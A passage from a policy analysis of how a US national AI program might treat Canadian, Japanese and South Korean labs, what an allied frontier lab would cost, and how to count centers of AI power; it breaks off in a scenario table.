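A US national program would probably leave out Canadian and Japanese labs and treat the two countries' governments and companies as customers. Cohere, Sakana AI and Preferred Networks train specialised or mid-sized models, so absorbing them would add little to the program's capabilities. The program would have more use for Canada's researchers and electricity, and for Japan's money and chip materials. SoftBank is unusual because it owns part of OpenAI and also builds Japanese models.

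### Cohere's German half

Aidan Gomez founded Cohere in Toronto in 2019 with Ivan Zhang and Nick Frosst. Gomez had co-written the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The company sells to businesses and governments that want to keep control of their data.

On September 16, 2026, Cohere signed an agreement to combine with Aleph Alpha, a developer of small language models in Heidelberg, Germany. Cohere says the combined company will have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and more than 1,000 employees. Regulators still had to approve the deal. Both companies call it a merger, but *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation* (Knauth, 2026) describes it as effectively a takeover of Aleph Alpha.

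Six weeks later, Cohere announced a funding round of up to C$7 billion (about $5 billion) at a valuation of C$35.7 billion. The German retail group Schwarz, the owner of Lidl, is leading the round after committing $600 million (Dina, *‘Frontier fatalism’*, 2026). Nvidia is also investing. Earlier American backers include AMD and Salesforce (Torys, *AI firm Cohere raises US$500 million*, 2025).

The Canadian government will invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere in stages, which would buy about 4.5% of the company at that valuation. In return, Cohere promised to keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters, create at least 1,000 technical jobs and commit at least C$1.7 billion to more computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026).

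The German government plans to buy a stake for one euro. Knauth reports that the stake comes with far-reaching special rights and that Berlin is considering a larger investment. The guarantees the digital ministry described cover jobs, research and investment in Germany but do not include an explicit veto over a sale. Even so, an American buyer would have to satisfy two governments that have just invested in keeping Cohere independent.

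### How good are Cohere's models?

Cohere does not train frontier models today. In October, Downing judged Mistral's Large 4 the best model from outside the United States and China, which puts Cohere behind Mistral, itself far behind the leaders. Cohere's recent releases include tools for translation, search and reading documents. Cohere's *North Mini Code* describes a coding model that needs little hardware to run and has 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), compared with about 1 trillion in Mistral's Large 4.

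Small models suit Cohere's customers, since a bank can run one on a few of its own chips. Cohere is also finding buyers for them. Its revenue was $240 million in 2025 (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*), and the company told Dina that its recurring revenue had grown more than 165% in the year to September 2026.

It isn't clear how far the new money will change this. Telecompaper's *Cohere raises CAD 7 bln from Canadian govt, Schwarz, BCE* describes the aim as building frontier models to rival American and Chinese ones. Sacra, an investment research firm, lists more modest plans for models for businesses, industry-specific products and long-term training compute.

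The promised spending on compute fits the modest plans better. At roughly $60,000 per chip, the amount Mistral borrowed for its French data center, C$1.7 billion (about US$1.2 billion) would pay for around 20,000 chips. That is 5% of the number Oracle planned to buy for one OpenAI site in Texas. Cohere could spend more than this minimum, but even the whole funding round would buy only about 80,000 chips.

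Those chips would also come from abroad. Nichols (2026) reports in *Aidan Gomez says Cohere won’t get into the business of making chips* that Gomez has ruled out designing chips in-house, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do.

### Canada's compute plan and the June ban

In December 2024 the Canadian government launched a C$2 billion Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, with up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers, C$700 million to attract private data centers and C$300 million to help smaller companies pay for computing. Sacra's *Cohere at $150M ARR* puts Cohere's share at $240 million, which the government announced in Canadian dollars.

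Cohere planned to use that money for capacity in a new Canadian data center run by CoreWeave, an American company. Canadian law would apply to the building, and police could stop anyone from removing the chips. But the US government could order CoreWeave to cut off a customer, and CoreWeave's engineers could do that remotely. The 2026 investment does not rule out the same problem, because Cohere promised only that the new infrastructure would be in Canada and did not say who would own it.

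The June ban made this gap harder to ignore because it reportedly covered Canada and the other Five Eyes countries too (dig.watch, *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty*). Prime Minister Carney first responded with a mild call to "build out and diversify".

He acted on it in the autumn by announcing the Cohere stake on the first day of a Canada–EU summit, hours after releasing Canada's first national security strategy in 20 years. McLauchlan (2026), in *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere*, describes the summit as part of an effort to build an alliance of middle powers that relies less on the United States.

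Cohere's growth was not all due to the ban. Cohere and Aleph Alpha had already announced their plan to merge in April, and Schwarz had promised its money that same month. The ban probably made it easier for Carney to justify spending public money on one company.

### Do defense ties make absorption easier?

Canada's defense industry is more closely tied to the United States than that of any other country in this comparison. US law has counted Canadian companies as part of the "national technology and industrial base" since the 1990s, and the Defense Production Act treats them as domestic sources. Canadian companies can also receive many controlled military goods without the export license that a French company would need.

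The US and Canada have a standard way to sign military contracts. If the Pentagon wanted Cohere's document-search software for its AGI program, it could sign a contract with the Canadian Commercial Corporation, a state-owned company, which would guarantee delivery and hire Cohere to do the work. Canadian suppliers have sold to the US military this way for decades. The program wouldn't need a treaty or have to buy Cohere shares.

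These ties would make it easier for Washington to buy from Cohere than from Mistral, but they don't give Canadians a right to use what the program builds. The June letter made no exception for Canada, even though Canada gets special treatment in defense trade. A Canadian supplier could therefore work on one part of the program without seeing the finished model, much as the wartime laboratory in Montreal got nothing from the plutonium plant at Hanford.

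Cohere could also lose its European business by working for the program. If it used the program's methods in its own models, it might need American permission under US export rules before sharing those models with its engineers in Berlin or selling them to the German army. Cohere could build a separate unit for American work, but it has just combined with Aleph Alpha to serve customers who want to avoid this kind of dependence.

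Canada still has a close industrial relationship with the United States, but its current government is also trying to loosen it. Carney said in June 2025 that Canada should no longer send three quarters of its military capital spending there, and in December 2025 Canada agreed to join the EU's defense procurement fund.

### What the Investment Canada Act could block

The Investment Canada Act gives the government two ways to stop a foreign purchase. A foreign buyer seeking control of a large company must show that the deal would be of "net benefit" to Canada. For private American buyers, this rule applies to companies worth more than around C$2 billion, far below Cohere's valuation. The cabinet can also block or undo an investment of any size that threatens national security, even a minority stake.

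In March 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, the Canadian government added economic security to the factors it weighs in national security reviews of foreign investments. Officials can now consider whether a deal would undermine Canada's economic security by tying a company more closely to a foreign economy, a concern that would apply directly to an American program's purchase of Cohere.

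In 2008 Canada stopped the American defense company Alliant Techsystems from buying the space division of MacDonald, Dettwiler and Associates, which had built a radar satellite with public money. But in 2020 it let the American software company ServiceNow buy Element AI, a Montreal start-up once seen as Canada's AI champion. ServiceNow wanted the researchers and wound down most of Element AI's work for customers.

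The act can't stop researchers from leaving one at a time. In February 1959 Canada cancelled the Avro Arrow, an advanced fighter jet, and NASA soon hired about 30 of Avro's engineers, some of the best in Canada, without buying the company. One of them, Jim Chamberlin, went on to lead the design of the Gemini spacecraft. An AGI program could recruit even more easily, because the North American trade agreement gives Canadian engineers and computer specialists a simple route to US work permits. They would still need security clearances for secret work.

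### Japan's specialised labs

Sakana AI's founders include Llion Jones, who co-wrote the transformer paper with Gomez. The Tokyo company is best known for getting more out of existing models. One of its methods combines parts of several open-weight models, tests the results and keeps the best combinations. Its AI Scientist system proposes experiments, writes the code, runs it and drafts a paper.

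These methods use far less compute than training a frontier model, but they need good models to start from. Early versions of the AI Scientist used models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If an American program cut off Sakana's access to such models, the company could switch to open-weight models, many of them Chinese, and its results would depend on how good those models were.

A US program might want Sakana's ideas, but it could read many of them in published papers. US intelligence agencies already have a connection to the company through In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investor that finds technology for them. In-Q-Tel joined the November 2025 funding round that valued Sakana at about $2.65 billion, but its stake doesn't let American officials direct Sakana's research.

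Preferred Networks trains its PLaMo language models from scratch. In 2024 it trained a version with 100 billion parameters on about 2 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so this version took about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, around 6% of the estimate for Mistral's Large 4. Many of Preferred Networks' later models have been smaller. It also designs its own AI chips, which no other independent lab in this comparison does, but it has relied on foreign factories to make them.

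NTT, the telephone company, has taken an approach similar to Cohere's. Its tsuzumi 2 model, released in October 2025, has 30 billion parameters and can run on a single chip. It handles Japanese business documents well for its size. That is useful to customers such as Japanese insurers, but would matter little to an American AGI program.

Some other Japanese models were built from foreign ones. Fujitsu developed its Takane model from one of Cohere's, and Rakuten built its first large language model on one of Mistral's. If labs outside the US program stopped publishing or licensing good models, these companies would have to find another base model or pay for much more training.

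### The state-backed Japanese model

Japan's economy ministry has subsidised computing for local developers since 2024 through its GENIAC program. The program paid for many fairly small projects, including the 100-billion-parameter PLaMo model. This helped companies learn to train models, but none of them got enough compute to approach the frontier.

In December 2025 Japanese media reported a more concentrated plan. The government would provide about ¥1 trillion ($6.4 billion) over five years, and SoftBank, Preferred Networks and others would set up a company to build a model with about 1 trillion parameters. The ministry's budget for the first year included ¥387 billion for domestic models, data and AI for robots.

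A trillion-parameter model would be as large as Mistral's Large 4, but not necessarily as good. At Mistral's cost per chip, ¥1 trillion would buy just over 100,000 chips if the company spent nothing on staff or electricity. That would be a large cluster by allied standards, but the chips would arrive over five years. American labs' compute would grow 32-fold in that time if it doubled every year.

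The plan makes more sense as a way to help Japanese industry. Companies such as Toyota and Fanuc, which have both invested in Preferred Networks, hold factory and robot data that American labs lack. A Japanese model trained on that data could be excellent at running machines without being close to AGI. This is the one area where a US program might want something from a Japanese lab, but it could probably get the data more cheaply by contracting with the manufacturers.

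### SoftBank on both sides

SoftBank had committed $64.6 billion to OpenAI by early 2026, for a stake of about 13%. That is ten times what the Japanese government planned to spend on its domestic model over five years. SoftBank also helps finance Stargate, OpenAI's project to build data centers in the United States, and has a joint venture that sells OpenAI's services to Japanese companies.

SoftBank's subsidiary SB Intuitions trains a family of Japanese models called Sarashina, the largest of which has about 460 billion parameters. SoftBank has also built a cluster of more than 10,000 Nvidia chips in Japan, partly with state subsidies. In a normal market, SoftBank can gain from both OpenAI's models and its own, since some Japanese customers want OpenAI's best model and others want a domestic model to handle their data.

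A national program would put these interests in conflict. If the program excluded Japan, the joint venture might have nothing new to sell, while demand for Sarashina would rise. But SoftBank would have far more money at stake in OpenAI than in its own models, so it would have a strong reason to stay on good terms with Washington and little reason to support a Japanese embargo on chip materials.

SoftBank's stake in OpenAI wouldn't give Japan much control over the program. When SoftBank bought the American telephone company Sprint in 2013, US officials required Sprint to have a government-approved security director on its board and to give the government a say over some equipment purchases. They could similarly let SoftBank keep its OpenAI shares while barring it from technical information. Japan would then share in the program's profits, if there were any, without learning how the model worked.

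### South Korea has more leverage than better labs

South Korea has run its national effort as a contest. In August 2025 the government chose five teams, led by Naver, SK Telecom, LG, NC AI and Upstage, and gave them access to chips and data. It planned to eliminate the weaker teams about every six months. It eliminated Naver and NC AI in January 2026. It objected to Naver's use of a component from a Chinese model, which suggests the government takes independence more seriously than some Japanese companies do.

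Nvidia agreed in October 2025 to supply more than 260,000 chips to the South Korean government and several large companies. If all the chips arrive, South Korea will have far more AI hardware than Cohere or Mistral has planned, though the buyers will use much of it for factories, cars and cloud services. South Korean models also trailed Mistral's in October 2026, according to Downing's ranking.

South Korea's main advantage is its dominance in memory chips for AI. SK Hynix and Samsung could ask for guaranteed access to the US program's models in return for steady chip deliveries. AI companies in Canada and Japan can't make the same offer. The South Korean government would have to decide whether to use this bargaining power for the country's AI labs or for its manufacturers, which employ many more people.

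### What Washington would want instead

| Lab | What it mainly trains | What a US program might want |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Small and mid-sized business models | Individual researchers; secure software |
| Sakana AI | Systems built from existing models | Research methods and a few researchers |
| Preferred Networks | Japanese-language and industrial models | Robot and factory data |
| SoftBank | Japanese-language models | Money for US data centers |
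| NTT | Small Japanese-language models | Little |
| South Korean teams | Large general models below the frontier | Little from the labs; memory chips from their country |

Canada's electricity could be worth more to the program than Cohere. The country generates about 600 terawatt-hours a year, so the 5-gigawatt training run that Belfield describes would use around 7% of it. But the provinces control most of the power supply. In Quebec, which has the largest hydroelectric system, any new project that needs at least 5 megawatts requires the provincial government's approval, so Carney couldn't offer Quebec's power in exchange for access to a model without the province's agreement.

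In its 2025 trade deal with the United States, Japan promised $550 billion for American projects that the US president selects, and the United States can raise tariffs if Japan refuses to pay. The first projects, announced in February 2026, included a 9.2-gigawatt gas power plant in Ohio led by a SoftBank company. The deal mainly gave Japan lower tariffs and a share of the profits, though Japan could have asked for access to AI models in return for financing power plants like this one.

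Both countries would therefore most likely become favoured customers, renting the program's models on better terms than most. US policy was already heading that way before the June ban. In July 2025 Trump ordered officials to promote exports of complete American AI packages, including chips, models and software, so that allies would build on American technology.

That arrangement might suit the Canadian and Japanese governments better than it suits their labs. If a Canadian ministry could rent a much stronger American model, Cohere would have to compete on privacy and price. Cohere would sell more if Washington shut Canada out, but Canadian hospitals and scientists would be worse off. The Canadian government owns about 4.5% of Cohere, so either outcome would slightly affect its finances.

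A favoured customer could still lose access overnight, as the June ban showed. To reduce that risk, Chatham House advises Britain to keep enough chips on its own soil for essential services. Canada and Japan could do the same, with Cohere and Preferred Networks supplying the backup models.

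## Could excluded allies build a frontier lab of their own?

A group of allied governments could probably build a model as good as today's best in about three years, for tens of billions of dollars, but the frontier would have moved on by then. To become a separate power center, they would have to stay near the frontier, which would take hundreds of billions of dollars and a steady supply of American chips that the US government could cut off. No government has offered money on that scale.

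### Who has the chips

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by the research organisation Epoch AI, which calculated the shares mainly from customs records. American allies share the remaining 18% with all other countries, including India, Malaysia and the Gulf states. The US share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), which uses the same data.

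Allies control even less compute than these figures suggest, because US companies own some of the chips in allied countries. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which all have chips there, owned about 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) compared known AI clusters in October 2025, measured in "H100 equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia chip. The United States had 1,079,000, China 231,000, and the other six G7 countries together 79,000. The US figure is about 14 times the total for its G7 partners, but the ratio is rough because the known clusters add up to less than a tenth of the 17.1 million H100 equivalents that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts worldwide.

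Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined appear to have less computing power than the single cluster Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, *The Compute Coalition*, 2026). Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that European AI data centers will grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 by 2031, with 37% of that in France. The forecast assumes that companies will build most of what they have announced.

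### What a US program could put together

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, July 2025) estimated that a US national project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 or Mistral's Large 4.

They reached it in two ways. First, they took a budget of $244 billion a year for three years, the same share of US output as the Apollo program at its peak. They assumed that 80% would go on hardware, that computing power per dollar would rise by 30% a year, and that the training run would last 100 days. This gave 1.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations. Second, they projected Nvidia's sales to American customers and assumed the project would get most of the chips. This gave 27 million H100 equivalents, more than Stanford HAI's count for the whole world, and about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations.

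No program started in 2025, so the 2027 date is now very unlikely. Berg and Ho also warn that a lab has to do smaller trial runs before such a big one, and that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chips. But their estimate now looks cautious about spending. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy report that the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, well over twice the yearly budget Berg and Ho assumed.

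Berg and Ho calculate that just pooling existing hardware would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and put it about a year ahead of schedule. The project could also take over chips now doing other work. Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the top labs.

### The bill for an allied project

Abecassis and colleagues put the cost of the leading training run of 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, at $480 million in hardware and electricity. They expect the cost of the leading run to grow 2.4 times a year, to about $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028. The cluster needed for the 2028 run would cost $20.6 billion. These projections are on the low side. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted runs costing $5–10 billion by 2026.

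Besides the final training run, a lab must pay for the compute used in experiments, in later stages of training, and by the AI agents that now write much of its code. Just after the June ban, Leicht (2026) estimated in *The Moonshot* that a complete allied project would cost about $500 billion over four years.

More than half of that, $275–300 billion, would buy 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the data centers to put them in. Staff would cost $65 billion. Another $80 billion would go toward keeping the support of voters and member governments, for instance through electricity subsidies and payments to towns near the data centers. The rest would pay for parts of companies such as Mistral and Cohere ($25 billion), rented chips ($25 billion), power and grid connections ($13 billion) and access to American coding agents ($3 billion). Leicht calls the total a rough approximation.

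Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders of an allied lab, because Britain, Japan and South Korea depend more on American security guarantees. Spending $125 billion a year would take about half a percent of the founders' combined economic output, a slightly larger share than the Manhattan Project took of US output at the project's peak. They could afford it, but their governments would be borrowing for a project with no proven customers.

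Even this project would have far less computing power than the American one. If a Blackwell chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, 3 million of them would equal about 7.5 million H100s, a little over a quarter of what Berg and Ho estimated for the United States.

### Power, people and security

Electricity is the easiest requirement for allies to meet. Leicht's chips would need 5–6 gigawatts, about a quarter of the European capacity forecast for 2031. Connecting a site quickly is harder. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy calculate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime, more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. They rank Finland and Canada high and Germany last, because German projects take longest. An allied project would therefore do better to build where it could connect soonest than to divide sites among its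 members.

Researchers are harder to get. Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the US and China. They argue that an inspiring project could "call home" many of these researchers. The figure overstates the talent available to the allies, since it includes people who settled in California years ago, and citations don't show who can manage a huge training run.

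Leicht proposes hiring people who have worked at frontier labs, because they know the labs' methods. He budgets for seven founders with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars each, about 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year, and 3,000 other staff. He warns that hiring may stop being a way to get these methods, as American labs let fewer employees see each other's work.

An allied lab would also have to protect its weights from Chinese and Russian spies, and perhaps from American ones. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may increasingly target AI data centers. Spreading a project across several countries would make it harder for one member to seize everything, but it would also give spies more buildings and people to target. A serious leak to China would give Washington a good reason to stop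 chip sales to the project.

### A worked example: matching today's best models

Leicht's $500 billion figure is the cost of catching up with a frontier that keeps moving. A smaller project could aim to match the best public models of December 2026. Suppose allied governments approve such a project in January 2027 and Washington lets Nvidia supply it.

Nobody outside the labs knows how much compute went into training today's best models. Epoch's rough estimate for Grok 4, released in July 2025, is 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If the largest training runs have grown fourfold a year since then, today's would use about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup>. A Blackwell-class chip running at 40% of its theoretical speed does about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so an allied lab would need about 350,000 of these chips to finish a run that size in 100 days.

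| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centers | 350,000 chips at $95,000 each, Leicht's price including the building | $33 billion |
| Rented chips during construction | One year, at a third of what Anthropic pays xAI for its Colossus cluster | $5 billion |
| Staff | 1,000 people for three years at $5 million a year each, close to Leicht's average | $15 billion |
| Electricity | 0.64 gigawatts for one year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour | $0.6 billion |
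| Security and overruns | 20% of everything above | $11 billion |
| Total | | About $65 billion |

Signing an agreement and hiring the leaders might take six months, building the data centers 18 months, and running experiments another six. The final training run would take just over three months, and further training and safety tests another three, so the model would be ready around the end of 2029. But Leicht thinks a well-run project could have a frontier model about two years after its launch.

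The amount of compute is the weakest assumption. Epoch's equally rough estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out a month after Grok 4 and scored slightly higher, is about an eighth as large. Using the GPT-5 estimate would cut the number of chips to about 46,000 and the total cost to about $30 billion, half of it for staff.

Chinese labs have needed even less compute. By Epoch's estimates, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 six months later with nearly 90 times less. At that ratio, the allied project could need only about 4,000 chips. But Mistral used about that many for Large 4, which performed far below the frontier, so buying the same amount of hardware wouldn't guarantee Moonshot's results.

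The money would buy capabilities that may soon be free. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index that combines many tests. If that continues, anyone will be able to download a model as good as today's best by about April 2027, more than two and a half years before the allied project would finish its own. Building a model at this level makes sense mainly as practice for something bigger, or as insurance in case companies stop publishing the weights of good models.

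### Chasing a moving frontier

By the time the allied model was ready, American labs would have spent three more years improving theirs. If the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year, the leading run at the end of 2029 will use roughly 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations, about 64 times as much compute as the allied one. Private companies would then have reached the size Berg and Ho estimated for a national project without a merger.

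The follower also has to buy more chips each year to keep its share of the world's new compute. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). If that growth continued, and allies bought 10% of the world's new compute in 2027 and the same amount of compute in each later year, their share would fall to 1.6% by 2029.

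AI agents could widen the gap. Leicht argues that a lab at the frontier uses its best agents to speed up its own research, while a follower has to use weaker agents or rent a competitor's. Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival frontier models. On this view, a lab that is a few months behind will gradually fall further behind.

The overall figures show little sign of this so far. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Moonshot's latest model was about three months behind in December on a different index. The lag is longer for some important skills, such as hacking, where open-weight models were six to seven months behind in October 2026.

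The standard tests may also overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones, but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see or train on. All these measurements come from a period when anyone could pay to use most frontier models and copy their answers, so the lag could be longer under a secretive US program.

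### The Oxford blueprint

Abecassis and colleagues offer the most developed plan for pooling allied resources, in a memo that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in November 2025. The 29 authors, who include the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, address it to "bridge powers", countries that have good researchers, data and some computing power but can't sustain frontier development alone. The memo doesn't list these countries, and most of its examples are European, though its authors also include people from Canada, South Korea and India.

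Each member would contribute money, computing power, data or staff. The arrangement would resemble the one at CERN, the European physics laboratory, where countries pay in proportion to their means. Countries that gave more could receive broader rights to license the models. Some countries would be founders, while others could join only as research partners. The memo gives no total budget, but it puts the cost of infrastructure at tens of billions of dollars and cites more than €20 billion of existing EU commitments.

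Member governments would oversee the partnership but leave daily decisions to its appointed leaders, to avoid the slow search for consensus that has held back other international projects. The partnership would have fewer main sites than member countries, so that enough researchers work in the same place. The proposal doesn't set out voting shares or explain what happens if a member leaves. Leicht considers a member's departure one of the biggest dangers, and would have governments commit most of their money and facilities in advance, in a form they couldn't take back.

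The partnership would train a large general model once, and members' companies would adapt it for their own uses. It would also fund many small research projects on new methods, especially for reasoning and reliability, and use the largest clusters only for the most promising few. The partnership would not try to outspend American companies, but Abecassis and colleagues cite DeepSeek and Mistral as evidence that clever design can partly make up for less money. They hope that banks, hospitals and governments would pay for a more reliable model.

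Leicht doubts that betting on new research can make up for having fewer chips. A new method might work, but American labs have more compute for testing ideas, so they would probably find it first or copy it quickly. The blueprint's approach does cost less, but it is a gamble on a scientific discovery, whereas Leicht's plan depends on whether governments will pay.

The memo's timetable has also slipped. It assumed that five European "gigafactories", very large public-private data centers, would each have more than 100,000 AI chips by 2027. The European Commission only opened the tender in July 2026, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) expects the first sites to start around mid-2028. Five gigafactories with the promised chips would together have more than the worked example requires, but they would have to stop serving other customers and be used together to train one model across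 several countries.

Both plans rely on American hardware. The blueprint says in an endnote that it assumes continued access to that hardware. Leicht would protect the supply by threatening to withhold chipmaking machines, and hopes that Nvidia, which wants many different customers, would lobby for the project in Washington. Brookings suggests stockpiling chips as well.

Washington might object before the project ordered anything. The United States leads Pax Silica, an agreement on AI supply chains that Japan, South Korea and the EU have signed. Brookings describes a letter the State Department drafted to tell governments that signing is incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations. It is unclear whether anyone sent the letter. It seems to have been aimed at a Chinese-led organisation, but its wording is broad enough to cover an allied frontier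 lab.

### British and European plans in 2026

In September, British technology executives asked the government to invest £20 billion in AI that Britain controls (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*). The government's own plan is worth £1.1 billion (SC Media UK, *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*).

The defense company BAE Systems wants a frontier model built and hosted entirely in Britain, so that the country can keep using advanced AI in a crisis (BAE Systems' *Why the UK needs its own ‘Frontier’ AI model* (2026)). It has joined BT and HSBC in backing Lumen Sovereign, a model from the British start-up Cosine. The Next Web's *Britain’s Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE* calls it a frontier model, trained on the public supercomputer Isambard-AI. Isambard-AI has about 5,400 older-generation Nvidia chips and would take more than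 40 years to do the training run in the worked example. Lumen Sovereign may therefore be useful and secure, but it won't compete with the best American models.

Germany's federal innovation agency, SPRIND, is running a contest to create new European labs. According to SPRIND's *What if the next frontier lab was yours to build?*, up to ten teams receive as much as €25 million each, and by autumn 2028 up to three winners will get help raising up to €1 billion each. The EU also plans a nonprofit Frontier AI Initiative. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, warns that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to afford frontier training.

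Japan's Noetra project has gone further than most of these plans. It has attracted 44 investors and plans a cluster of about 27,500 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, according to Brookings. Noetra focuses on robots and factories, and expects to have its main robotics model around 2030.

| Proposal | Money | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Leicht | $500 billion over four years | One allied lab at the frontier |
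| Abecassis and colleagues | Tens of billions of dollars for infrastructure | Joint models at or near the frontier |
| EU gigafactories | Up to €10 billion public, at least €20 billion private | Up to seven large data centers |
| British executives' letter | £20 billion | AI under British control |
| British government plan | £1.1 billion | National control over critical digital resources |
| SPRIND | Up to €25 million per team, then up to €1 billion raised by each winner | Up to three new European labs |

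Only Leicht's proposal is large enough to compete with American labs at their present rate of growth, and Leicht doesn't expect anyone to carry it out. The British executives want £20 billion (about $27 billion), which would nearly pay for the cheaper version of the worked example. SPRIND's winners will start raising their money in two years. Abecassis and colleagues expect a single leading training run to cost about six times what each winner could raise by then.

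### The case for renting or downloading

Skeptics think allies should spend this money elsewhere. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian think tank, notes that France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland have all put billions into domestic AI without matching the leading American or Chinese models. Using a weaker model matters most in defense, where missing a piece of malware can cause serious harm. The think tank would rather Australia negotiate priority access for trusted allies, with the strongest models reserved for security agencies and vetted organizations. Australia could offer minerals, data centers and safety testing in return.

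Others propose that allies build on models that are already free. Brookings argues that cheap Chinese open-weight models, which are close to the frontier, weaken the commercial case for spending heavily on another general model. It recommends that allies adapt these models where that is safe and concentrate on software for power grids, hospitals and railways, whose operators care who controls it. The Tony Blair Institute's *The UK Doesn’t Need Its Own ChatGPT* (2026) concludes that Britain can't compete at the frontier and proposes a national open-source lab.

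Accepting a slightly worse model may also make economic sense. Chatham House expects Britain's gains from cheap AI to depend more on its electricity, laboratories and factories than on which models it can use. A drug company that takes ten years to test a medicine may lose little by designing it with a four-month-old model. To be worth $500 billion, an allied lab would have to be more useful than the power stations and factories the same money could build.

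Those who favor an allied lab reply that the United States can break a promise of access. *Against Comparative Advantage* gives an example of Washington already using access in diplomacy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly told the Japanese government during a visit that selected Japanese banks would get Anthropic's Mythos. The US could also apply pressure without a full ban by rationing use or slowing the service down. The United States Studies Centre itself reports that Australia waited two months for an earlier version of Mythos.

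Abecassis and colleagues also doubt that developers will keep releasing good open-weight models. They expect security agencies to block releases once the models become dangerous enough, which would widen the gap with closed models. Some licences already forbid uses that governments need. The licence for Meta's Llama, for example, bars most military applications. This argument is stronger for American models than for Chinese ones, since Washington can't stop Moonshot from publishing. But Beijing could, so an ally that relied on Chinese releases would depend on Beijing's decisions instead of Washington's, though it could keep any weights it had already downloaded.

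Leicht rejects the middle option of funding a lab that stays a few months behind the frontier. If the United States keeps selling its models, allies can buy better ones than that lab would produce. If it stops, the lab can no longer study or copy them, and being second may be worth little. This argument doesn't cover short cutoffs like the June ban, which a ministry could get through by running an open-weight model on its own chips.

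## Would a US merger leave fewer or more centers of AI power?

A US merger would leave fewer companies able to build frontier AI, whatever happened to the allied labs. It could leave more countries able to build it, but only if shutting allies out made their labs much stronger than they are now. If those labs stayed small, the United States and China would remain the only two countries able to build it.

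### Counting companies or states

Merging OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into one project would turn three companies into one, but it wouldn't change the number of countries with frontier labs. Someone who fears that a small group of people will control AGI has good reason to count companies, while someone who fears that one country will dominate the rest would count countries.

Frontier AI development is already much more concentrated by country than by company. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured both using Epoch AI's data on model releases. Concentration by company in 2025 was equivalent to about 20 developers of equal size. Concentration by country in early 2026 was equivalent to only 1.8 countries of equal size, down from about 3.4 in 2023, though the 2026 figure is provisional because it covers just 23 models. These figures count every release equally, regardless of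 the model's quality. Chinese organizations released 79 of the 164 models in the 2025 sample and American ones 68, although the best models were American.

Counting each American lab as a separate center of AI power may overstate how independent the labs are. The June ban showed that Anthropic needs permission to deploy its models, which a separate center of power would not. But a national program would also tell Anthropic what to train next, which the Commerce Department didn't do.

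### The effective number of poles

A simple count gives a small lab in Toronto as much weight as OpenAI. Economists avoid this problem by weighting each actor by its share of the market. The same method gives an effective number of poles:

N = 1 / Σs²

Here s is each actor's share of the world's AI capability, and N is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. With four equal actors, N is 4. If one actor has 97% and three others have 1% each, N is 1.06, because squaring makes small shares negligible. Competition authorities use the sum of squares to judge company mergers, and political scientists use its inverse to count the parties in a parliament.

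The largest share affects N the most. If one actor has 75% of the world's capability, N can't exceed 1.8, no matter how many rivals split the rest.

### An invented example

In this invented example, three US labs have 25% of world capability each, two Chinese labs have 10% each and one allied lab has 5%. The squares of these shares add up to 3 × 0.0625 + 2 × 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.21, and the effective number of poles is the inverse of that sum, about 4.8. The table shows how various mergers change that number, treating a merged program as one company. The last column counts states with at least 10% of world capability.

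| Scenario | US | China | Ally | N by company | N by state | States with 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | 3 × 25% | 2 × 10% | 5% | 4.8 | 1.7 | 2 |
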